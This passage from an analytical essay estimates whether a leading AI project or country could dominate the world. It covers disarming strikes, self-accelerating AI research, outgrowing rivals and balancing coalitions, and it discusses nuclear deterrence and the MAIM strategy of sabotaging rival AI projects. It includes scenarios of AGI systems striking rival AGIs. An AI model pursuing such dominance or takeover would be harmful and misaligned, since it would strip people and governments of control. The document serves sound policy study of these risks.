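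Human leaders have held back from using a lead before. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), notes that the United States did not gain control of the world by building the first atomic bomb. The United States had no nuclear-armed rival until 1949 and never tried to disarm the Soviet Union by force. This is only one case, though, and the early American arsenal was too small to make victory certain. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* offers a guess, without a calculation, that the leading AI project will try to become dominant with a probability of two-thirds. In one of the essay's scenarios, a government that could dominate the world chooses to share power equally instead.

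A leader may also not know that it leads. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and the follower is 15 days behind. The leader's attack succeeds because it is ready on day 30, and the follower's defence is not ready until day 35. If the follower attacks and the leader defends, the attack fails because it is not ready until day 45, and the leader's defence is ready on day 20. An AGI that thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind can therefore expect an attack to succeed at most half the time, and it risks being attacked without a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about who leads makes attacks less likely. Wu raises the possibility that rivals work in secret, which would add to this uncertainty.

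With more than two actors, the leader has to beat every rival. If each strike had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of disabling all five of five rivals would be 59 per cent. The leader would also have to divide its resources, which would slow each attack. But more competitors don't always help. If all rivals have the same attack and defence times, the closest follower is the hardest to beat, and a leader that can beat it can beat the rest. Twenty distant imitators with the same software would then add no protection. Rivals with different kinds of systems would add some, because one weakness would not expose them all. The draft recommends increasing the number of AGI projects, but acknowledges that this would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems.

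The model also leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that a follower has no reason to make concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway. For the same reason, they suggest keeping AGIs ignorant of each other's capabilities, so that none is confident enough to strike. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a later paper about conflict between AIs and people, Goldstein instead recommends measuring AI capabilities better. The two recommendations are consistent, because accurate information helps rivals who can make a deal, but if an attacker will never bargain, ignorance can still discourage it from striking. Governments and companies bargain with each other, so secrecy looks like the worse policy while they direct the AI systems.

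### Whether a strike could disarm a nuclear state

In the model, an attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence. One AI system might do this to another by destroying every copy of its rival and the rival's means of rebuilding. But a laboratory that disabled all other laboratories would still not be a singleton, because governments could overrule it.

To dominate nuclear-armed states, the leader would have to disable nearly all their weapons before those states noticed, and then prevent them from rebuilding. It would also have to be confident that the strike would work, despite never having rehearsed it against the real targets.

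Destroying the weapons one by one looks close to hopeless. If a state has 100 launchers and each strike has an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, the chance that at least one survives is roughly one in ten. The introduction to another interview by Rodriguez, on AI and nuclear deterrence, describes dominance as a massive gamble even for a country with a 95 per cent effective first strike.

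A cyberattack on the command network could avoid this problem, because a single failure might stop every launcher from receiving orders. The same introduction calls this perhaps the most plausible route. A bunker 700 metres underground would survive an AI-targeted strike, but the digital networks that connect it to the weapons could still be hacked. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, replies that states can thoroughly air-gap their command systems, or physically separate them from outside networks. Air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium centrifuges, but an attacker would need to be sure of crossing every gap in every rival's system at about the same time.

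Believers in dominance expect AI to bring both cyberattacks of this kind and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves itself very rapidly. But a missile shield requires sensors and interceptors, which take time to build and are hard to hide. The leader might be able to design a shield within months but need longer to deploy it.

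IAPS argues that if takeoff lasts months to years, China will probably have time to notice an American project and respond, unless capability jumps unexpectedly. Takeoff time therefore matters in a race between nuclear states, even though it cancels out in the model. The follower can disperse its missiles or threaten war before it has its own AGI.

Rivals may notice a project without being able to stop it in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that foreign inspections of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came two years after a defector revealed it. The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence officials warn their government that a rival could disable their country's entire nuclear force within three months. A government given that warning might attack first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), analysts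 since Thucydides have seen such power shifts as a cause of war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explicitly assumes, without trying to prove, that gaining a decisive advantage would be possible but not trivially easy for an American national project. On the arguments available, a surprise strike that disarms every nuclear state looks unlikely to succeed soon after takeoff, but more plausible if the leader can prepare undetected for years.

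### Turning the chance of a strike into part of c

For a race among nuclear states, the model's probability is only one factor in c. The leader must also try to dominate, and its strike must get past defences that existed before the race. Suppose the timing favours the leader with a probability of 0.92, and the leader tries to dominate with a probability of two-thirds, which is the guess in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*. If a well-timed strike has a 10 per cent chance of disarming the other nuclear states, the chance that the race ends in the leader's domination is about 6 per cent. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance, that rises to about 31 per cent.

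These inputs are illustrative, and they aren't independent, because a leader is more likely to try if it expects to succeed. More evidence would help most on whether nuclear forces would survive, since experts disagree widely about that, while better evidence on timing could raise 0.92 to 1 at most. The calculation also covers only sudden victories. A leader that can't disarm its rivals by surprise could still overpower them gradually if its lead keeps growing.

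## Estimate whether a lead grows until one side wins

A leader could also win without a strike if its advantage grew every year until the others had to accept its terms. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much AI progress speeds itself up and how easily followers can copy the leader's advances.

### The same delay under different kinds of growth

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader but starts L months later. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t), the follower's is C(t − L), and the leader's advantage is the ratio C(t)/C(t − L).

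If capability doubles every T months and the follower stays L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower at any date. With a lag of two months and a doubling time of six, the leader is 1.26 times as capable today and will still be 1.26 times as capable in ten years.

With diminishing returns, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. For example, suppose both sides' capabilities grow by the same fixed amount every month, and the leader starts L months before the other side. After t months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the other side's is t/(t − L), which falls towards 1 as t grows.

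If growth is faster than exponential, the lead explodes. Suppose capability equals 1/(time left) before some date at which the formula reaches infinity. With s months left, the leader's capability is 1/s and the follower's is 1/(s + L), so the ratio is

1 + L/s.

The table gives the leader's advantage for a lag of two months, with the limit of the explosive case at month 24.

| Kind of growth | After 12 months | After 23 months | Three days before month 24 |
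|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount every month | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Doubling every six months | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1/(time left) | 1.17 | 3 | 21 |

After a year, the explosive case has the smallest lead of the three, so a narrow gap between AI developers today is weak evidence that the gap will stay narrow.

Real capability can't grow to infinity. If progress stops at a ceiling, the follower reaches it two months after the leader, and the lead disappears. If the ceiling is the level the leader reaches three days before its growth curve would go to infinity, the leader is at least ten times as capable as the follower for about five weeks. An advantage this large lasts roughly as long as the lag, so the leader has to turn it into something permanent before the follower catches up.

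Progress can also speed up without becoming infinitely fast. If the doubling time fell from six months to one and then held steady, while the lag stayed at two months, the leader's advantage would rise from a factor of 1.26 to a factor of 4 and stay there.

### Measuring the lag

It is hard to say what "twice as capable" means for an AI system. The research group Epoch AI combines results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, since it only requires knowing when the leader and the follower each reached the same score.

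Some of the lag comes from computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate a relation between the index and the computing power used in training, which implies that doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. They also cite estimates that the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. If both trends continue, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, ten from computing power and seven from algorithms.

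A rival with equally good algorithms and half the leader's computing power would therefore be a little over three months behind. With a tenth of the computing power, it would be nearly eleven months behind. These rough figures may understate how far behind the smaller developer would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones, so a follower with little computing power can gain less from the same ideas.

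Public scores also leave out the laboratories' internal systems, which matter most for c. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself could pull ahead while its public score stayed the same. For now, outsiders must rely largely on what the laboratories choose to disclose.

### Whether AI research feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed while AI kept improving the algorithms behind it. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency keeps falling. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth accelerates without outside help, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration.

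More efficient algorithms affect further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. Older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, have only the first effect. Its elasticity there is well below 1, so steady growth has required ever more researchers. Even if AI did all the research, it might not set off explosive growth, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI became better at finding them.

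The paper turns this condition into a number that a laboratory could check:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort has approximately doubled the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, just as doubling the computing power does.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the research effort again. This requires each point to add about 15 per cent.

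Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that using AI benefited engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. They would have needed to become about eleven times as productive to reach it.

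The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity and engineering is only one part of research. A wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and putting a different estimate into the same formula changes the threshold a lot. If frontier efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18 per cent a point. If it grows tenfold, the highest estimate on their list, the threshold falls to 7 per cent and the laboratories might already have crossed it. The threshold also depends on how fast research effort grows. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold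 in six months. If total effort were growing sixfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold would be about 25 per cent.

The paper's conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable best guess with a wide margin of error. The feedback is also getting stronger. Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, but the comparison measures judgement about what to try next, which people had expected to remain a human strength for longer.

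Forecasts differ, partly because they are about different events. In August 2025, superforecasters gave a median chance of 8 per cent, and experts 20 per cent, that a central measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. His estimate is consistent with either of the earlier ones, since a system might build its successor no faster than people built earlier systems.

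### Why a speed-up might not last

AI may improve some parts of its own training much more than others. Amdahl's law then limits the gain, as it did for the team with a human in it. If AI almost eliminates half the cost of training, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If followers can make the same improvement a few months later, the leader has an advantage only until then.

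A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. In an extreme case in the paper, better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips eventually stops improving, however good its algorithms are. This would favour the richest developers over the cleverest ones. Good data could also run short, and people may refuse to host data centres. Local opposition helped to cancel at least twenty American projects in the first three months of 2026.

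Being good at AI research is also different from being good at everything else. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A leader could speed up in those fields but progress slowly in manufacturing or diplomacy, and its lead in power would then be much smaller than its lead on tests. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. But they also warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power.

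Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" only for a system that helps build a successor which can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if more workers are doing that work in parallel. A rival with enough money could match that speed-up by running more copies of an ordinary model, but it would find a recursive gain harder to buy, because that depends on having the best model.

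How long each generation takes also matters. If a laboratory needs four months to improve its model and train the successor, a two-month lead equals half a generation. If it needs a week, the same lead equals about eight generations.

### Whether one country could outgrow the others

Money creates another loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which train better models. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Today a country can't turn its output directly into more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect such AI to accelerate growth much.

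If growth does accelerate in this way, and countries neither trade nor copy one another, each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets the speed. The growth rate is kY, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and its formula reaches infinity after ten years. It has three times the other's output after five years and eleven times after nine. This is the explosive case from earlier, with the smaller country following the same path ten years behind.

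Trade is the first problem for a country that hopes to win this way. Economies that trade freely grow as a unit, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with others, the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share that starts at a quarter can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring America's share to about 73 per cent.

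No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines and skills from many countries, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. Forethought doesn't consider this decisive. If every country lost the same share, one that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would soon recover if economies were doubling every few weeks. It could also separate from its trading partners gradually.

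Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with extra thinking time. Forethought argues that this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon copied and improved on such techniques. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model they can buy access to, and they can buy robots and take them apart to see how they work.

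If the United States led in AI, the most profitable use of its AI might be to tell German workers how to make better robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge needed to build the next generation. American companies would compete to make such deals. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid the deals, and the country would give up a great deal of business.

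A made-up example shows how copying can limit a lead even when the leader does better research. Suppose the leader's own research adds two more index points a month than its rival's, and the rival copies a fifth of the existing gap each month. The gap stops growing at ten points, because the rival then gains two points a month by copying. If secrecy cut the copying to a twentieth of the gap, the gap would grow to forty points. The lead would grow without limit only if copying stopped or the leader's extra progress kept accelerating.

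Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort. Forethought considers it more likely that the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, would extend their current limits on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind.

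But such an alliance would be a singleton only if it had one authority that could overrule its members. It might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, binding commitments or, within a single country, the government could prevent the split.

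Space could make a temporary lead permanent. When an economic leader runs out of new technology to discover, the others catch up, but by then the leader may have claimed most of the solar system's energy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can only be captured in space. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the new resources, which would preserve its lead without increasing it.

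A single company has a harder task. Forethought imagines one that gains a monopoly on advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and machines. To overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion before its monopoly ends nine months later, it would need to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, as Forethought had earlier estimated for the period after AI reached human level, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion. The author later added that doubling might be much faster with an AI that had just emerged from an explosion in software progress. Even then, the company would need its government not to intervene while it became an industrial superpower.

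### Whether rivals combine against a leader

Rivals who see a leader's advantage growing can join forces against it, and a well-known theory of international relations predicts that they will. Its most influential advocate, Kenneth Waltz, held that hegemony, one state's domination of others, leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where no state managed to conquer all the others.

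The eight case studies in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) test the theory elsewhere, including in the Assyrian Empire, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China's Warring States. The contributors counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system. They also examined behaviour separately from results, since states might have tried to balance and lost.

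The result was hegemony "over and over again". *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) also presents this research. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (Oxford University Press, 2019) similarly argues that Europe's long balance of power can't be generalised, with China as the main counterexample. The Chinese empire absorbed its rivals and then dominated East Asia for long periods.

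Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Every threatened state benefits if another resists the leader, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Some join the leader for a share of the gains, and the leader can encourage this by offering separate deals. States may also disagree about who the real threat is, and an alliance against an old power can clear the way for a new one. Copying the leader's reforms is also often difficult, because powerful people at home would lose from them.

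These cases are less alarming here than they first appear. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it. They include the Roman Empire, although it never conquered Parthia or most of the German tribes. A singleton must be able to stop every threat to its rule, so many historical hegemonies would not qualify. The cases also come from a world where conquering farmland directly made a state richer, and where growing faster than its neighbours was rarely enough for a state to dominate them.

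*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing leading land powers from leading sea powers. European great powers regularly combined against a land power that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leaders or sea powers that were equally dominant at sea. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examines five centuries of alliances and finds that when the leading sea power grew stronger, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller. More states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson suggest that sea powers mainly wanted access to markets, so other great powers had less to fear from them.

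A leading AI developer looks more like a sea power than a land power, because it sells something customers want and can grow without taking territory. Other companies and countries may therefore partner with it, rather than unite against it, until they are too far behind to resist. But the leading sea powers didn't go on to conquer the other great powers, so we can learn little from their history about what happens when a friendly trading power later wants to rule.

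Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a political scientist's blog post about his review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong version of the theory. A weak version might hold, in which states often resist a leader but don't reliably produce a balance. For estimates of c, this means that rivals will probably resist a leader but may not succeed.

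### How far AI developers resemble states

Laboratories behind the leader could try to catch up by pooling their computing power. The estimates above suggest that two equal followers who did this for one training run would gain about 4.5 points, or a little over three months, and that three would gain about five months. This could be enough to catch a leader whose progress was steady, but not one that was years ahead or improving every week. The followers would also have to show one another their best methods, and the second-placed laboratory might get a better offer from the leader.

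Laboratories can copy each other more easily than ancient states could. A king who wanted to copy a neighbour's army might have had to take land from his own nobles. A laboratory that wants to copy a training method needs a few engineers who understand it and enough chips to run it, and it rarely has to overcome internal opposition. Laboratories that are behind should therefore stay closer to the leader than ancient states did.

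Unlike the ancient empires, companies also have governments above them. A government can break up a company, take it over or order it to stop, and it has strong reasons to act if the company is becoming more powerful than the state. If the lead grows over several years, officials have time to notice. A company is therefore much less likely than a country to win gradually, although a government that depends on the company for its own work may be slow to act.

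AI might weaken a traditional limit on the size of empires. Kaufman and colleagues note that empires grow when their rulers find better methods of administration and faster ways to send messages. Rome relied on governors who could rebel and officials who could take bribes. A country administered by obedient AI systems would have fewer of these problems and could keep its gains more easily than any empire in the case studies.

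### Adding gradual victories to c

For one side to win gradually, AI progress must accelerate for long enough, the leader must prevent most copying, and its rivals and its own government must fail to stop it. Multiplying the chances of these conditions gives a rough estimate, provided that each chance assumes the earlier conditions hold. For example, someone might give acceleration a 40 per cent chance, preventing most copying 25 per cent, and rivals and government failing to stop the leader 50 per cent, which makes the chance of a gradual victory 5 per cent.

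The second and third numbers are easy to underestimate if you imagine today's world. If the leader is improving every week, copied techniques may be out of date before the follower can use them, and a coalition that takes a year to negotiate comes too late. Raising these numbers to 50 and 70 per cent brings the total to 14 per cent.

The earlier examples of a sudden strike gave about 6 per cent if nuclear forces were hard to disarm and 31 per cent if they were not. If one side can still win gradually whenever no strike succeeds, a 5 per cent chance of a gradual victory raises c to between 11 and 34 per cent, and a 14 per cent chance raises it to between 19 and 41 per cent. All these inputs are illustrative. Measurements of how much each new model adds to research productivity would be the most useful evidence for revising them, because a figure that stayed well above 15 per cent a point would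 make the explosive case much more likely.

Victory by a strike would probably come soon after the leader gained the ability to carry one out. Outgrowing the world could take a decade or more, and the rivals would have to avoid war with each other throughout.

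## Judge whether rivals of similar strength stay at peace

If nobody wins the race, several powers remain, and h includes the danger of war between them. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because one country held them alone for four years and then had to coexist with a rival that also held them.

### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a month of the first test, when no other country had the bomb, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The United States didn't use its lead to rule the world, partly because it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and had sent most of its wartime army home.

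The United States did offer to give up its atomic monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect freely, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and by the end of the year the talks had effectively failed.

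Much of the dispute was about which side had to trust the other first. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. A plan to put superintelligence under joint control would face the same problem if one country were ahead.

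When a rival was about to catch up in nuclear weapons, some people were tempted to attack first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Russell mainly hoped that the threat of war would force Soviet leaders to accept international control. In 1950 the US Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, but his government disowned the speech. American officials also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

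In a 2026 column for Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu writes that atomic bombs were used in war only when one country had them, and that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had them too. He thinks the same logic may apply to AI, so the United States has no reason to rush ahead even if it can't reach an agreement with China.

Basu is right about the bombings, but he overstates how much rivals explain the restraint that followed. The two attacks came three days apart at the end of a world war, and the United States then used no nuclear weapons for the next four years, even though no rival had them. It later lost the Vietnam War without using them against an enemy that had none, although that enemy had nuclear-armed allies. Many scholars attribute the restraint partly to a taboo against using nuclear weapons.

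When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then made no more nuclear attacks in the four years before its monopoly ended. People can cite this record for or against a single ruler. But the United States was a democracy with few bombs and a lead it knew would end, so its restraint is weak evidence about how a ruler with a permanent lead would behave.

### The long balance and its accidents

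The balance that followed has lasted 77 years without a nuclear war, though one nearly started several times. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed it was a false alarm.

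If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent, the world would have had only a 2 per cent chance of getting through 77 years without one. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had a 46 per cent chance, and at 0.1 per cent, a 93 per cent chance. So 5 per cent looks too high, but the record is only weak evidence about whether the true figure is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If something hasn't happened in n years, a common rule of thumb puts its chance of happening next year at 1/(n + 2), which here is about 1.3 per cent.

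Even this may make the balance look safer than it is. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of AI models in simulated crises, points out that we can only observe crises that ended without nuclear use. If one had led to a war that killed nearly everyone, few people would be left to study the record.

### What deterrence needs

Deterrence worked under four conditions: each side could see roughly what weapons the other had, each could strike back after the worst attack the other could make, leaders had at least a few minutes to decide, and neither side could win by moving first. AI could weaken all four, some more than others.

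AI most obviously makes it harder for rivals to see each other's strength. Satellites can count missile silos, but a trained AI model is a file, and the same data centre can serve shoppers and design weapons. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They can also make a model considerably more capable after training. AI might also help rivals monitor each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke an agreed limit, whereas a human inspector would learn the rival's secrets. No such system is ready for a treaty to rely on.

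A credible threat of retaliation depends on weapons that survive the first attack, and submarines are probably the most important safeguard. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "transparent ocean", in which AI-assisted sensors reveal where the submarines are, and about AI that can find every mobile launcher on land. Better missile defences could also intercept missiles fired by the weapons that survived. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1972 and signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. A treaty against finding submarines would be much harder to check, since the sensors that find them also have peaceful uses.

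Leaders already had little time to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, and a cyberattack may leave less. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI can still write the assessments and draw up the options that a president has ten minutes to read. This condition is also in tension with the previous one. Payne cites an experiment suggesting that an automated threat may be more credible because humans have less control over it. A state that automates its response to make its threat more convincing gives up the pause that Petrov used.

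A small calculation shows why the fourth condition matters so much. Suppose a state values peace at 100, being struck first at 0, and striking first at F. If it thinks there is a chance q that its rival is about to strike, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q). It does better to strike when

q > 1 − F/100.

If the rival can always hit back, F might be 5, and the state would strike only if it were more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. If AI makes a disarming strike feasible and F rises to 60, the state would strike if it thought the chance of an attack was just over 40 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to suspect the other.

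Equal strength doesn't solve this problem. Two rivals with identical arsenals can both have an F of 60, and then each has to worry about being second. A weaker state whose weapons are certain to survive an attack is a safer neighbour than an equally strong state whose weapons are easy to destroy.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Building superintelligence may endanger rival states before anyone fires a weapon. In a strategy published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state can't safely let a rival finish building it. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They conclude that states will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that the expectation of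 sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spy on the rival's developers.
2. Secretly degrade its training runs or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack its data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres.
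5. Threaten other assets or begin wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this standoff is the default, whether or not anyone signs a treaty. Burying a huge data centre to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear to everyone, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect projects so that nobody mistakenly bombs a data centre that only runs a shopping service. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it gives rivals time to reach an arrangement that is easier to verify.

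MAIM is only partly comparable to mutual assured destruction. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to wreck a rival's project before it is finished. If MAIM works, it lowers c, because no leader can pull away. But it does so by making attacks on major powers a normal part of policy, which could raise h.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

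A state can't sabotage a project in time if it doesn't know how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why rivals are hard to watch. Chips and data centres are visible, but a new algorithm may matter more, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many of them at several sites. And spying to monitor a rival looks just like spying to steal its methods.

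Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or might miss a new kind of model altogether. Most alarms could be false, because real bids for dominance should be rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is about to make a real bid, and that intelligence agencies catch 90 per cent of real cases and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless years. Of every 1,000 such years, 18 would bring a correct alarm and 49 a false one, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong.

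Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their strategy. They add that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which leaves time to react. The first point is fair, but a laboratory that expects sabotage has more reason to hide its progress, so the strategy may reduce the visibility it depends on. Inspections could fix this, but rivals would have to agree to them first.

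Even a well-informed state has to know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the red line in nuclear deterrence is a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. MAIM's main red line is large numbers of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that this line comes dangerously late, and that a state can approach it in steps, each too small to justify an attack. The productivity gains that laboratories report have in fact grown gradually. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

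Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. This shows that a vague line can deter something everyone recognises as an attack. But training a better model is an ordinary commercial activity, and a company might cross a vague line without noticing.

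MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the critique describes, the two sides often sabotaged each other continually, and both still made progress, but more slowly. If sabotage can only cause delay, a state that believes its survival is at stake will carry on, and its rival will have to threaten something worse. Researchers at RAND add that a state which gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well try.

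Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a project still helps. A state that has to harden its laboratories has less to spend on research, and one that ignores repeated warnings has revealed its intentions. They say other states could then consider "sober next steps", which presumably means much higher rungs of the escalation ladder. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When China was close to getting nuclear weapons, the United States considered an attack and decided against it.

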